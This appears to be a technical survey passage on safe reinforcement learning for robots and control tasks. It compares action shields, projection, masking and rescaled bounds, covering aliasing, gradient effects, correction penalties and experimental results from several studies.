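When an action has several components, aliasing can hide part of the proposal and preserve the rest. If the quadrotor's two thrusts may differ by at most 0.05, the shield changes both (0.9, 0.5) and (0.8, 0.6) to (0.725, 0.675). The total thrust stays at 1.4, but the learner can't tell how far apart the proposed thrusts were. More information is lost at a corner of the safe set. If two components each have an upper limit of 0.1, the shield changes both (0.2, 0.9) and (0.6, 0.3) to (0.1, 0.1).

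*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) analyses two ways of adding a shield to an actor-critic algorithm. Aliasing causes a different problem in each.

One approach treats the shield as part of the environment. The critic then estimates the value of the proposed action, and it should give every proposal beyond the limit the same value because they all have the same result. Suppose the drone should descend, but the actor proposes a climb of 0.3 metres. Proposing 0.2 metres would have the same result, so an accurate critic has zero slope at 0.3 and gives the actor no gradient for changing its proposal.

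In the other arrangement, the shield counts as the last layer of the policy. The critic estimates the value of executed actions only, and its slope at an executed action of 0.1 correctly indicates descending. But the program updates the network by multiplying that slope by the shield's derivative, the rate at which the executed action changes with the proposal. At a proposal of 0.3 the derivative is zero, so the update is zero too.

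For the quadrotor, multiplying the critic's slope by the shield's derivative replaces both components with their average. A slope of (3, 1) becomes (2, 2), which still pushes the actor to increase total thrust. But a slope of (−1, 1), which would bring thrusts of 0.9 and 0.5 closer together, becomes (0, 0), so the gradient no longer moves the actor back toward safety.

Markgraf and colleagues expect aliasing to do more harm when the shield is part of the policy. A neural network fitted to data tends to smooth out the corner at the limit, so a learned critic may keep some slope where a perfect one would be flat. The shield's derivative is exact, so the gradient is always zero in the direction lost to aliasing.

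A policy that draws random actions can also learn by comparing the results of different draws. In the opening example, 27% of the draws are already safe and lead to different results. But if training narrows the standard deviation to 0.1 while the mean stays at 0.8, only about 0.1% of the draws are safe, and the learner has almost nothing to compare.

### The best policy is still available

Aliasing makes a good policy harder to find, but doesn't rule one out. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same whether the correction is treated as part of the policy or as part of the environment. Both treatments describe the same sequence of state, proposed action, correction and result.

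For some algorithms the two arrangements are equivalent throughout training. One is advantage actor-critic (A2C), a simpler relative of PPO with a random policy and a critic that estimates the value of states, V(s), instead of actions. In its simplest form, A2C judges a step by

r + γV(s′) − V(s)

This expression doesn't contain the action, so it doesn't matter whether the program labels the proposed or the executed action "the action". Either way, the update changes the probability of the proposed action. If the two versions start from the same weights, they therefore make identical updates and end with identical policies. The result does not cover TD3, whose critic takes the action as an input. Markgraf and colleagues also exclude PPO and SAC from their analysis because these algorithms modify the basic gradient.

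*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* compares learning behind a shield with the best policy that never violates the constraints. It assumes a perfect shield, which changes an action only if the action could take the system out of the largest possible invariant set. Such a shield leaves every safe policy unchanged, so the best safe policy is still available. Because the shield never executes an unsafe action, no policy behind it can earn a higher return than the best safe policy. Any policy that comes within ε of the best return behind the shield is therefore within ε of the best safe return, as long as the same shield stays in place.

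The paper concludes that a sufficiently permissive shield doesn't reduce performance in the long run. This is consistent with the problems of aliasing, because the theorem doesn't cover how long learning takes. It also doesn't cover a cautious shield that excludes the best safe action. The paper also proves that an algorithm guaranteed to converge on ordinary problems will converge with the shield, but deep reinforcement learning algorithms rarely have such a guarantee.

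The paper's experiments suggest that severe aliasing can be harmless. Its shields replaced every unsafe action with one from a learned fallback policy, so all unsafe proposals in a state had the same result. On two driving tasks, with five runs per method, SAC trained with these shields matched or exceeded the final returns of SAC without a shield. The shield that simulated the consequences of each action also made learning much faster in a task that rewarded fast circling close to a wall. It made less difference in a task where the direct route to the goal was often safe.

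### What to record after a correction

Krasowski and colleagues describe four choices for what a learner can store after a correction. Suppose the drone's reward is minus its distance from the hover point. At 0.8 metres it proposes a climb of 0.3, the shield allows 0.1, and in still air it reaches 0.9 metres. With a penalty equal to the square of the correction, the records are:

| Choice | Recorded action | Recorded reward |
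|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | 0.3 | −0.9 |
| Proposed action with a penalty | 0.3 | −0.94 |
| Executed action | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| Both | 0.3 and 0.1 | −0.94 and −0.9 |

The next state is the one that the drone really reached in every case.

PPO and A2C must be trained on the proposed action, here 0.3, because they adjust the probability of actions drawn from the current policy. Algorithms such as TD3 and SAC can learn from actions that the current policy did not draw, so they can also be trained on the executed action, 0.1. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) compares learning from the executed action to learning from an expert.

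If TD3 or SAC records only the executed action, the critic never trains on climbs above 0.1 metres. The actor may still propose 0.3 metres, and its update then follows the critic's slope at that point. That slope is extrapolated from safe actions, so it could push the actor towards either larger or smaller climbs. Storing both records avoids this problem because the critic also trains on the unsafe proposal and its penalty.

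### Making corrections costly

The usual remedy for aliasing is to subtract a penalty from the reward that grows with the size of the correction:

w × ‖a − a′‖²

Here a is the proposed action, a′ is the executed one and w is a weight. With w = 1, the penalty is 0.04 for proposing 0.3 and 0.16 for proposing 0.5. The critic's curve now slopes downward beyond the limit, so the actor moves back towards safe proposals. The critic's estimate also includes future penalties, so the policy can learn to avoid states where corrections are likely.

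This penalty applies before any harm occurs, unlike a penalty for crashing. A deterministic policy can avoid it entirely by proposing the safe action, so in principle the best safe behaviour stays optimal at any penalty weight w. Avoiding it is harder for a random policy near a limit, because some sampled actions fall past the limit. If the mean is exactly at the limit and the standard deviation is 0.5, the penalty averages 0.125w per step. A large weight therefore pushes the policy away from the limit, even if the best action is there.

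A reward penalty can't fix the problem when the shield is part of the policy, because the actor's gradient is still the critic's gradient multiplied by the shield's derivative. Other researchers therefore add the squared correction directly to the actor's training objective. This *added loss* bypasses the critic and restores the missing gradient direction. But it depends only on the current correction, and its gradient shrinks to zero as the action reaches the limit, so it doesn't move the policy further inside.

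Markgraf and colleagues propose to solve this with a *penalty critic*, a second network that estimates the discounted total of present and future corrections for each proposed action. The actor follows the ordinary critic's gradient, taken through the shield, minus the penalty critic's gradient, which doesn't pass through the shield. This can move the policy inside the safe set if doing so avoids later corrections.

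### How well the remedies work

Markgraf and colleagues tested both arrangements with TD3 and A2C on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, balancing a planar quadrotor, steering a point around obstacles, and running a household's battery and heat pump. They trained each version seven times and tried weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2 for each remedy. These are the average returns with TD3, using the best weight for each remedy:

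| Task | Shield in environment | With reward penalty | Shield in policy | With added loss | With penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Household energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Putting the shield in the policy without a remedy was worse in every task except the pendulum, partly because some runs never converged. This fits the prediction about the missing direction. Both remedies for this arrangement improved its average return in all four tasks.

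The added loss did best in navigation, where the best safe action usually lies on the limit, and the penalty critic did better in the other three tasks. The added loss's household result is doubtful because the paper prints the same figures for TD3 and A2C at all four weights, and one set was probably copied by mistake.

The reward penalty was less successful, lowering TD3's average return at every weight in the pendulum and household tasks. The trained pendulum policy needed almost no corrections even without a penalty. In the household task, a weight of 1 reduced corrections from about 17 per simulated day to none, but also lowered the return from −16.1 to −23.1.

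With A2C, the two unmodified arrangements gave identical results, as the theory predicts. On the pendulum, the reward penalty raised the average return from −177 to −25 at a weight of 0.5, but only to −156 at a weight of 2. With the added loss, the average stayed between −7 and −8 at every weight. In navigation, every remedy made A2C worse, and a reward penalty with a weight of 1 increased corrections from 57 to 100 per episode. Markgraf and colleagues attribute the trouble in this task to the difficulty of balancing safety against performance.

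Results varied widely around these averages. In navigation, the standard deviations with TD3 were mostly around 20, larger than most of the differences between methods. Picking the best of four weights also favours the versions with a remedy. Markgraf and colleagues nevertheless found in statistical tests that, with TD3, at least one remedied version with the shield in the policy always matched or beat the reward penalty.

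Training with the shield in the policy took 3.6 to 12.5 times as long as training with it in the environment, because it required differentiating through an optimisation problem. Adding a penalty to the reward took no extra time. Markgraf and colleagues consider a shield in the environment a strong starting point, especially where it is hard to choose a weight.

### Exact gradients through a shield

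TD3 estimates the effect of an action with a critic. Some newer algorithms instead use a simulator that calculates how the reward changes with the action. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* tests shields with one of these algorithms, short-horizon actor-critic (SHAC). The gradient passes through the shield, so the missing direction matters here too. The paper proves that projecting an unsafe action always removes at least one direction from the gradient, which leaves no gradient if the action has only one component.

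The experiments used ten runs per method. On the pendulum, which has one action component, two runs with projection and one without a shield never converged. The paper attributes this difference to the lost gradient, but a difference of one run is weak evidence. The effect was clearer on the quadrotor, where the average return was −157 without a shield and −333 with projection. Adding the squared correction to the training objective restored performance to about the level of unshielded training.

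The ray mask shrinks an action's distance from the centre of the safe set. This weakens the slope along the ray but never removes a direction. If the full action space and the safe set are discs with the same centre, and the safe set has a tenth of the radius, the slope towards the centre falls to a tenth. On the quadrotor, the ray mask's average return was −251, between those of projection and no shield.

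The researchers also tried ignoring the ray mask's derivative, so that the slope passed through unchanged. This closed the gap on the quadrotor, but five of the 30 runs across the three tasks got stuck. The unchanged slope can point in the wrong direction when the action with the highest reward is unsafe.

### Adding the shield before or after training

An engineer could avoid these complications by training without a shield and adding one afterwards, at least if training takes place in simulation. But the policy may then rely on actions that the shield blocks. It can also repeatedly command actions beyond a limit, and the shield's corrections then make the commands jump back and forth, which engineers call *chattering*.

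Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured these effects with PPO and a predictive filter on a simulated quadrotor, training each version five times. The drone had to follow a figure-eight path that extended slightly beyond its permitted area. Policies trained without the filter or any penalty earned a return of 222 out of a possible 250 on their own, but only 200 once the filter was added. Policies trained with the filter, a penalty on corrections and safe starting positions earned 214 with the filter and chattered less than half as much by the paper's measure.

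The gain in return was modest, since training with a simple penalty for violations and no filter gave 210. The filter made a much bigger difference to safety during training, when violations occurred in 0.22% of steps with it and at least 67% without it. Some violations remained because the researchers had softened the filter's limits so that its optimiser always had a solution.

The filter also cut the number of training steps needed to reach a return of 200 by a factor of 2.5, but each step took about five times as long to compute, so training in simulation took roughly twice as long overall. The saving in steps would matter more on a real machine, where each step takes a fixed time and a crash can cause damage.

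The researchers then took policies trained in simulation and flew each one five times on a real drone, where the highest possible return was 375. Training with the filter raised the average return from 264 to as much as 316, although a penalty for violations gave 312 on its own. *FAITH*, a separate simulation study, also reports lower returns when a policy doesn't train through its filter.

### What rescaling avoids

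One-to-one rescaling avoids action aliasing, so the critic has no flat region caused by corrections. The derivative of the mapping is never zero as long as the bounds don't meet. The learner also doesn't need a correction penalty, because rescaling replaces corrections.

Clipping the normalised action to [−1, 1], instead of using a truncated curve or a tanh function, would bring aliasing back. In the opening example, about 34% of the draws are above 1, and clipping would map them all to the upper bound of 0.5.

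Rescaling can still weaken the learning signal. The linear function multiplies the slope by half the width of the interval, so an interval 0.2 wide leaves a tenth of the original slope. Rescaling also makes it harder for a stochastic policy to reach a limit exactly. If the upper limit is 0.5 and the policy has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1, projection executes 0.5 almost every time. A rescaled policy with the same standard deviation averages only about 0.44, even when its truncated distribution is centred on an output of 1.

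The household task in *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* may be an example of this problem. PPO scored about −2,300 with projection and −339,000 with the ray mask. The paper attributes the difference to good actions often lying on the limit, but SAC got its best result on that task with the ray mask, so this can't be the whole explanation.

### Removing the shield after training

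A policy can perform well behind a shield without learning where the limits are. Suppose a car's policy is rewarded only for speed and always proposes 30 metres per second. A projection shield lowers this to the highest speed that passes the check, so the car slows down for every lorry. Nothing in the reward trains the policy to brake, so without the shield the car crashes into the first slow vehicle it meets.

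A penalty for corrections provides such a reason, if it is large enough. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues evaluated their filtered policies again without the filter:

| Penalty weight | Return with the filter | Return without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| 1 | 214 | 31 |
| 10 | 211 | 211 |
| 100 | 202 | 202 |

The weight that gave the best return with the filter was therefore a very poor choice for flying without it. Without the filter, a weight of 10 preserved the average return, but the results varied much more. All the policies, including those trained with the largest penalty, violated the constraints once the filter was gone, so a good return without a shield is not evidence of safety.

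Run time assurance is an aerospace term for shielding. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) concludes that training with a shield always risks making an agent dependent on it. The risk matters most if engineers plan to use the shield only in training, for example because the final machine has too little computing power to run it.

A policy trained with rescaled bounds also needs them, because the action that each output produces depends on the current bounds. If the program stops updating the bounds and uses the full range from −1 to 1, an output of 0.8 that used to produce a safe action of 0.35 now produces an action of 0.8, which is above the safe limit of 0.5.

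## Experiments that compare bounds with shields

The two main experiments on whether a policy learns faster with bounds than with a shield gave conflicting results. In one, a shield that replaced unsafe actions scored best on average. In the other, bounds did much better in some tasks and about equally well in the rest. Bounds might be expected to speed up learning because rescaling avoids action aliasing.

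### One set of safe states, three methods

Krasowski and colleagues compared action replacement, action projection and continuous action masking on two balancing tasks, the inverted pendulum and a quadrotor that flies in a vertical plane. They tested five learning algorithm variants, with ten training runs for each. All three methods used the same set of safe states, so none had a better model than the others.

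All three methods kept the system safe. Replacement had the best average performance, although it is the simplest to build and discards the policy's proposed action whenever the safety check fails. Krasowski and colleagues also report that subtracting a penalty from the reward each time the check intervened generally improved training, though not for every combination of method and algorithm.

The averages combine quite different cases. On the quadrotor with TD3, masking scored best, at −0.16. Two of the five variants used discrete actions, and their results are weak evidence about bounds on a continuous action, because a discrete mask doesn't have to fit the safe actions inside an interval.

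The continuous masks were also at a disadvantage because their safe boxes had to share a centre with the full action range. For the toy drone at 0.8 metres, that requirement cuts the safe range from [−0.5, 0.1] to [−0.1, 0.1]. A shield would still allow a descent of 0.4 metres, but the masked policy can't descend that fast, even though it may need to in that state.

The three methods therefore had the same safe states but different usable actions. The benchmark is good evidence about centred boxes but weaker evidence about bounds whose two ends can move independently, such as the braking rule or the joint limits.

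### Four tasks with better-fitting sets

Stolz and colleagues removed this restriction in their 2024 experiments by using zonotopes, which can be off-centre and slanted. They trained PPO on four tasks with ten random seeds per method. The comparison methods included plain PPO and PPO with a shield that replaced each forbidden action with a random permitted one, but they did not include projection.

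After training, they ran each policy ten times. The average returns were:

| Method | Obstacle task | 2D quadrotor | 3D quadrotor | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | −71.0 | −0.80 | −1.00 | 1 |
| Random replacement | −60.2 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 235 |
| Ray mask | −20.5 | −0.26 | −0.63 | 1,942 |
| Generator mask | 18.6 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 1,444 |
| Distributional mask | −13.7 | −0.23 | −0.66 | not run |
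| Permitted share of all actions | 70% | 28% | 25% | about 8% |

In the obstacle task, the agent is a point that must reach a goal on the far side of a circular obstacle. It gains 100 points for reaching the goal and loses 100 for a collision. On every other step it loses 1 point plus its distance to the goal, so pausing or taking a long detour quickly lowers its score. An agent that approaches from 10 units away at 1 unit per step loses about 60 points before it gains the 100.

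All three masks beat replacement by about 40 points or more here, with standard deviations of around 20. But part of that gap probably comes from how the researchers tested the finished policies. During training, each policy drew random actions, and the replacement agent often reached the goal. In the final test, each policy always proposed its average action, and the replacement agent never reached the goal in ten sample runs. It may have learned to rely on randomness to get around the obstacle.

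### Near-ties on the quadrotors

The reported quadrotor returns are negative, although the printed reward formula gives only positive numbers. They look like average rewards per step with 1 subtracted, which would make −1 the worst possible score and 0 the best.

On the 2D quadrotor, replacement and the three masks all scored between −0.23 and −0.26, with standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.05. The distributional mask had the best score in the final test but a lower reward than the other three methods at the end of training. These differences are so small that the order means little. Plain PPO was clearly worse in the final test, and three of its ten training runs never converged.

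Interval bounds suit this task poorly because the safe pairs of thrusts lie roughly along a diagonal strip. According to the task's equations, keeping the difference between the two thrusts above about 0.33 eventually tilts the craft past its 15-degree limit. The largest axis-aligned box that keeps the difference below 0.33 covers less than 4% of the action space.

That alone doesn't explain why Stolz and colleagues often found no solution with intervals, since any strip of nonzero width contains a small box. The failures may have come from numerical problems or from an extra requirement, such as a fixed centre. Even a successful search would have left the policy only a small range of actions.

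The 3D quadrotor task is a better test of ordinary interval bounds. Its four actions control vertical acceleration and three angular accelerations, and the experiment used one generator per action, aligned with that action. Every safe set is therefore a box aligned with the action axes, whose centre can move, and the generator mask amounts to linear rescaling. The generator mask scored −0.68, the same as replacement. The ray mask scored slightly better, at −0.63, and plain PPO learned nothing useful. Bounds in this form did no worse than the shield, but their only clear advantage was faster convergence during training.

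### The walking robot

The walker is a simulated two-legged robot with six motor commands, each between −1 and 1. The researchers limited total power by requiring the squares of the six commands to add up to no more than 1. This limit represents a battery that can't supply every motor at full power, and it doesn't prevent falls. Because the limit is the same in every state, the task tests the mapping of actions into a restricted set but not state-dependent bounds.

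Plain PPO scored about 1 because an episode ended whenever a command broke the limit, and more than 92% of uniformly random commands break it. When the researchers trained PPO without the limit, it averaged 2,178, but only 0.05% of its commands would have met the limit. The ray mask enforced the limit and averaged 1,942, about 11% less. That difference is small compared with the standard deviations of around 1,000.

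Random replacement did far worse, at 235, which isn't surprising because walking requires coordinated commands. If the policy proposes 0.6 for every motor, the ray mask reduces each command to about 0.24 and keeps the proportions between them. The replacement shield substitutes six numbers unrelated to the proposal. A projection shield would also keep the proportions, reducing each command to about 0.41, and for this limit it would need only a division. It might have done much better than random replacement, so the walker result doesn't show that shields in general perform poorly.

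The generator mask probably scored lower because its network had to produce 36 numbers to control six motors, one for each generator of the zonotope that the researchers used to approximate the power limit. In preliminary tests with a 12-generator zonotope, which excludes more permitted actions, the generator mask did better than the ray mask.

Stolz and colleagues suggest, based on the obstacle and quadrotor tasks, that masking beats replacement when the safe share of actions is not too small. That pattern rests on only three tasks, and the walker task does not fit it. The walker has the smallest share of permitted actions, yet masking has by far its largest advantage there. The kind of action a task requires may matter more than how many actions are allowed.

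### Running times

On the walker, training took 1.6 times as long with the generator mask as with plain PPO, 2.5 times as long with replacement, and 2.7 times as long with the ray mask. The researchers left out the distributional mask because it would have taken about 170 times as long as plain PPO, or about 60 hours instead of 21 minutes.

These ratios exclude the main cost of state-dependent bounds, because the walker's permitted set never changes and needs computing only once. The other tasks give a more realistic picture:

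| Training time relative to plain PPO | Obstacle task | 2D quadrotor | 3D quadrotor | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator mask | 16 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| Random replacement | 18 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| Ray mask | 19 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 2.7 |
| Distributional mask | 36 | 3.9 | 6.3 | about 170 |

The obstacle task's dynamics are so simple that computing the safe sets takes nearly all the training time. Simulation and learning take longer on the quadrotors, so the ratios are lower.

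Replacement took about as long as masking because this version also computed the whole safe set, to sample from it at random. A shield with a backup controller only has to check the proposed action. The table therefore doesn't show that shields and bounds generally take the same time.

### Why the rankings differ

The disagreement is small, because Krasowski and colleagues tested only balancing tasks, and replacement was about as good as masking on the two balancing tasks in the later study. Replacing an unsafe action with a random safe one may do little harm when a machine only has to stay near one position and the safe set contains only actions that keep it under control. It does much more harm when the machine has to travel in a particular direction or coordinate six motors, and masking's large advantages came from tasks of that kind.

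The shape of the action sets probably explains much of the remaining difference. Off-centre zonotopes let a masked policy use strong corrective actions that centred boxes exclude. This exclusion probably mattered less for the earlier study's quadrotor, which has separate actions for thrust and rotation. With TD3, masking did best on that task.

The learning algorithm also matters. The later study used only PPO, which can compare the results of different random draws. TD3 relies on the slope of its critic. Random replacement gives every unsafe proposal in a state the same expected result, so that slope is flat. This could explain why masking outperformed replacement with TD3 on a task where the two methods performed about the same with PPO, but neither study tested this.

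Tuning also makes the comparison less certain. Stolz and colleagues tuned each method separately, with 50 trials per task. On the obstacle task, the selected learning rate was about 0.0000019 for replacement and 0.0008 for the ray mask, more than 400 times as high. At such a low rate, the network trained with replacement may not have finished learning. A longer search might have found better settings for replacement and narrowed the 40-point gap.

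Krasowski and Thumm worked on both studies, so the different rankings don't come from rival research groups. The shared authorship also means that much of the direct evidence comes from one circle of researchers, using related code and similar tasks.

### Projection against other mappings

Projection is the shield most like a bound because it changes the proposed action as little as possible. Car following allows a simple comparison because the safe set can be a single interval, which lower and upper bounds can match exactly. In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Cruise Control*, Keck, Zöllner and colleagues (2021) restricted a car-following policy's output to a safe set for each state, mainly to prevent rear-end collisions. According to the survey by Krasowski and colleagues, masking converged slightly faster than projection in this study.

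*Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints* (Kasaura, Miura and colleagues, 2023) uses TD3 and SAC on simulated robots with several types of action constraint. It compares projection with two mappings that move actions along a ray from the centre of the feasible set.

*α-projection* leaves feasible actions unchanged and moves any infeasible action towards the centre of the feasible set until it reaches the edge. It is a shield, but it corrects in a different direction from ordinary projection. All infeasible actions on the same ray from the centre still end at the same point, so some aliasing remains. When the action has only one component, α-projection is identical to clipping.

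The other, *radial squashing*, moves every action and is closer to a bound. If c is the centre, a the proposal and b the point where the ray through a leaves the feasible set, the executed action is

a′ = c + tanh(‖a − c‖/‖b − c‖) × (b − c)

When the toy drone's safe moves run from −0.5 to 0.1 metres, the centre is −0.2. A proposed climb of 0.4 metres is twice as far from the centre as the upper limit is. Since tanh 2 is about 0.96, the drone climbs 0.089 metres, just inside the limit. Different proposals always give different actions, and the slope is never exactly zero, but it can become very small. It is about 0.07 for the proposal of 0.4 metres and about 0.0002 for a proposal five times as far from the centre as the limit, which would be of little help to a learner.

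Kasaura and colleagues found that both ray methods were competitive with the existing algorithms and needed less computation. Surprisingly, ordinary projection performed about as well as specialised algorithms when it was part of the environment and the critic trained on the policy's original proposals. One of those specialised algorithms, Neural Frank-Wolfe Policy Optimization, avoids the zero slope by choosing a feasible target action with the critic's help and training the actor to move towards it.

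Placing the projection inside the policy network did not beat the simpler arrangement of projecting actions in the environment, and it could take a long time to run because the program must solve a projection for every stored state it trains on. With batches of 256 states, each update requires solving 256 optimisation problems, while a projection in the environment requires only one per real step.

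Aliasing looks less damaging in these results than the theory might suggest, at least with these algorithms and constraints. Markgraf and colleagues describe the benchmark as focusing on deterministic policies and static safety constraints. They extended the comparison of projection methods to stochastic policies and state-dependent limits. Their description of the benchmark is slightly too narrow, because it included SAC and its α-projection stored a separate centre for each state. But a limit on what a motor can do now differs from a bound that must preserve a safe action for every later step.

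More recent evidence is also mixed on whether projecting an action works better than mapping it into the safe set. In *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the ray mask performed better than projection on a quadrotor with one algorithm but much worse on household energy with PPO. Grams found that the best method for avoiding obstacles seemed to depend on the task.

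### Larger robots, wrong models and equal knowledge

In the two main studies, the largest task with state-dependent sets had four actions and 12 state variables. The walker had six actions, but its permitted set was fixed. These results provide little evidence about a humanoid with 29 joints, for which computing an invariant set may be impossible. Some masks would also become slow. The distributional mask's random walk takes 216 steps for six actions and would take 24,389 for the humanoid. Learned shields with no proof of safety already run on robots of that size, so a useful experiment would compare them with learned bounds that also have no proof.

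The main comparisons also gave each method a safety model that suited the simulator. A wrong model could change the ranking, because some methods choose actions near the edge of the calculated safe range more often than others. If the earlier policy, with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5, has a calculated safe range from −1 to 0.5 but the true upper limit is 0.45, about 76% of actions are unsafe under projection, compared with about 8% under linear rescaling of a truncated curve and 6% under random replacement. Training could narrow this difference, since a rescaled policy can also learn to stay near its upper limit. Researchers could measure the effect of a wrong model by computing the safe sets for one level of wind or braking and then testing the policies at another.

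The hardest condition to meet in these comparisons is giving every method the same safety information. Krasowski and colleagues gave every method the same safe states, but their masks used centred boxes that left out some safe actions. Stolz and colleagues gave masking and replacement the same action sets, but they gave plain PPO no comparable information and did not include projection. The highway study compared bounds with penalties but did not include a shield.

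In a fair test, researchers would compute one set of safe actions for each state and give it to every learner. One learner would rescale its actions into the set, others would have their unsafe actions projected or replaced, and another would receive a penalty that grew with its action's distance from the set. The braking formula would suit this test because it takes almost no computation and gives a single upper limit on speed. The researchers would need to tune each method's settings separately, including the penalty weight, and count violations during training as well as in the finished policies.
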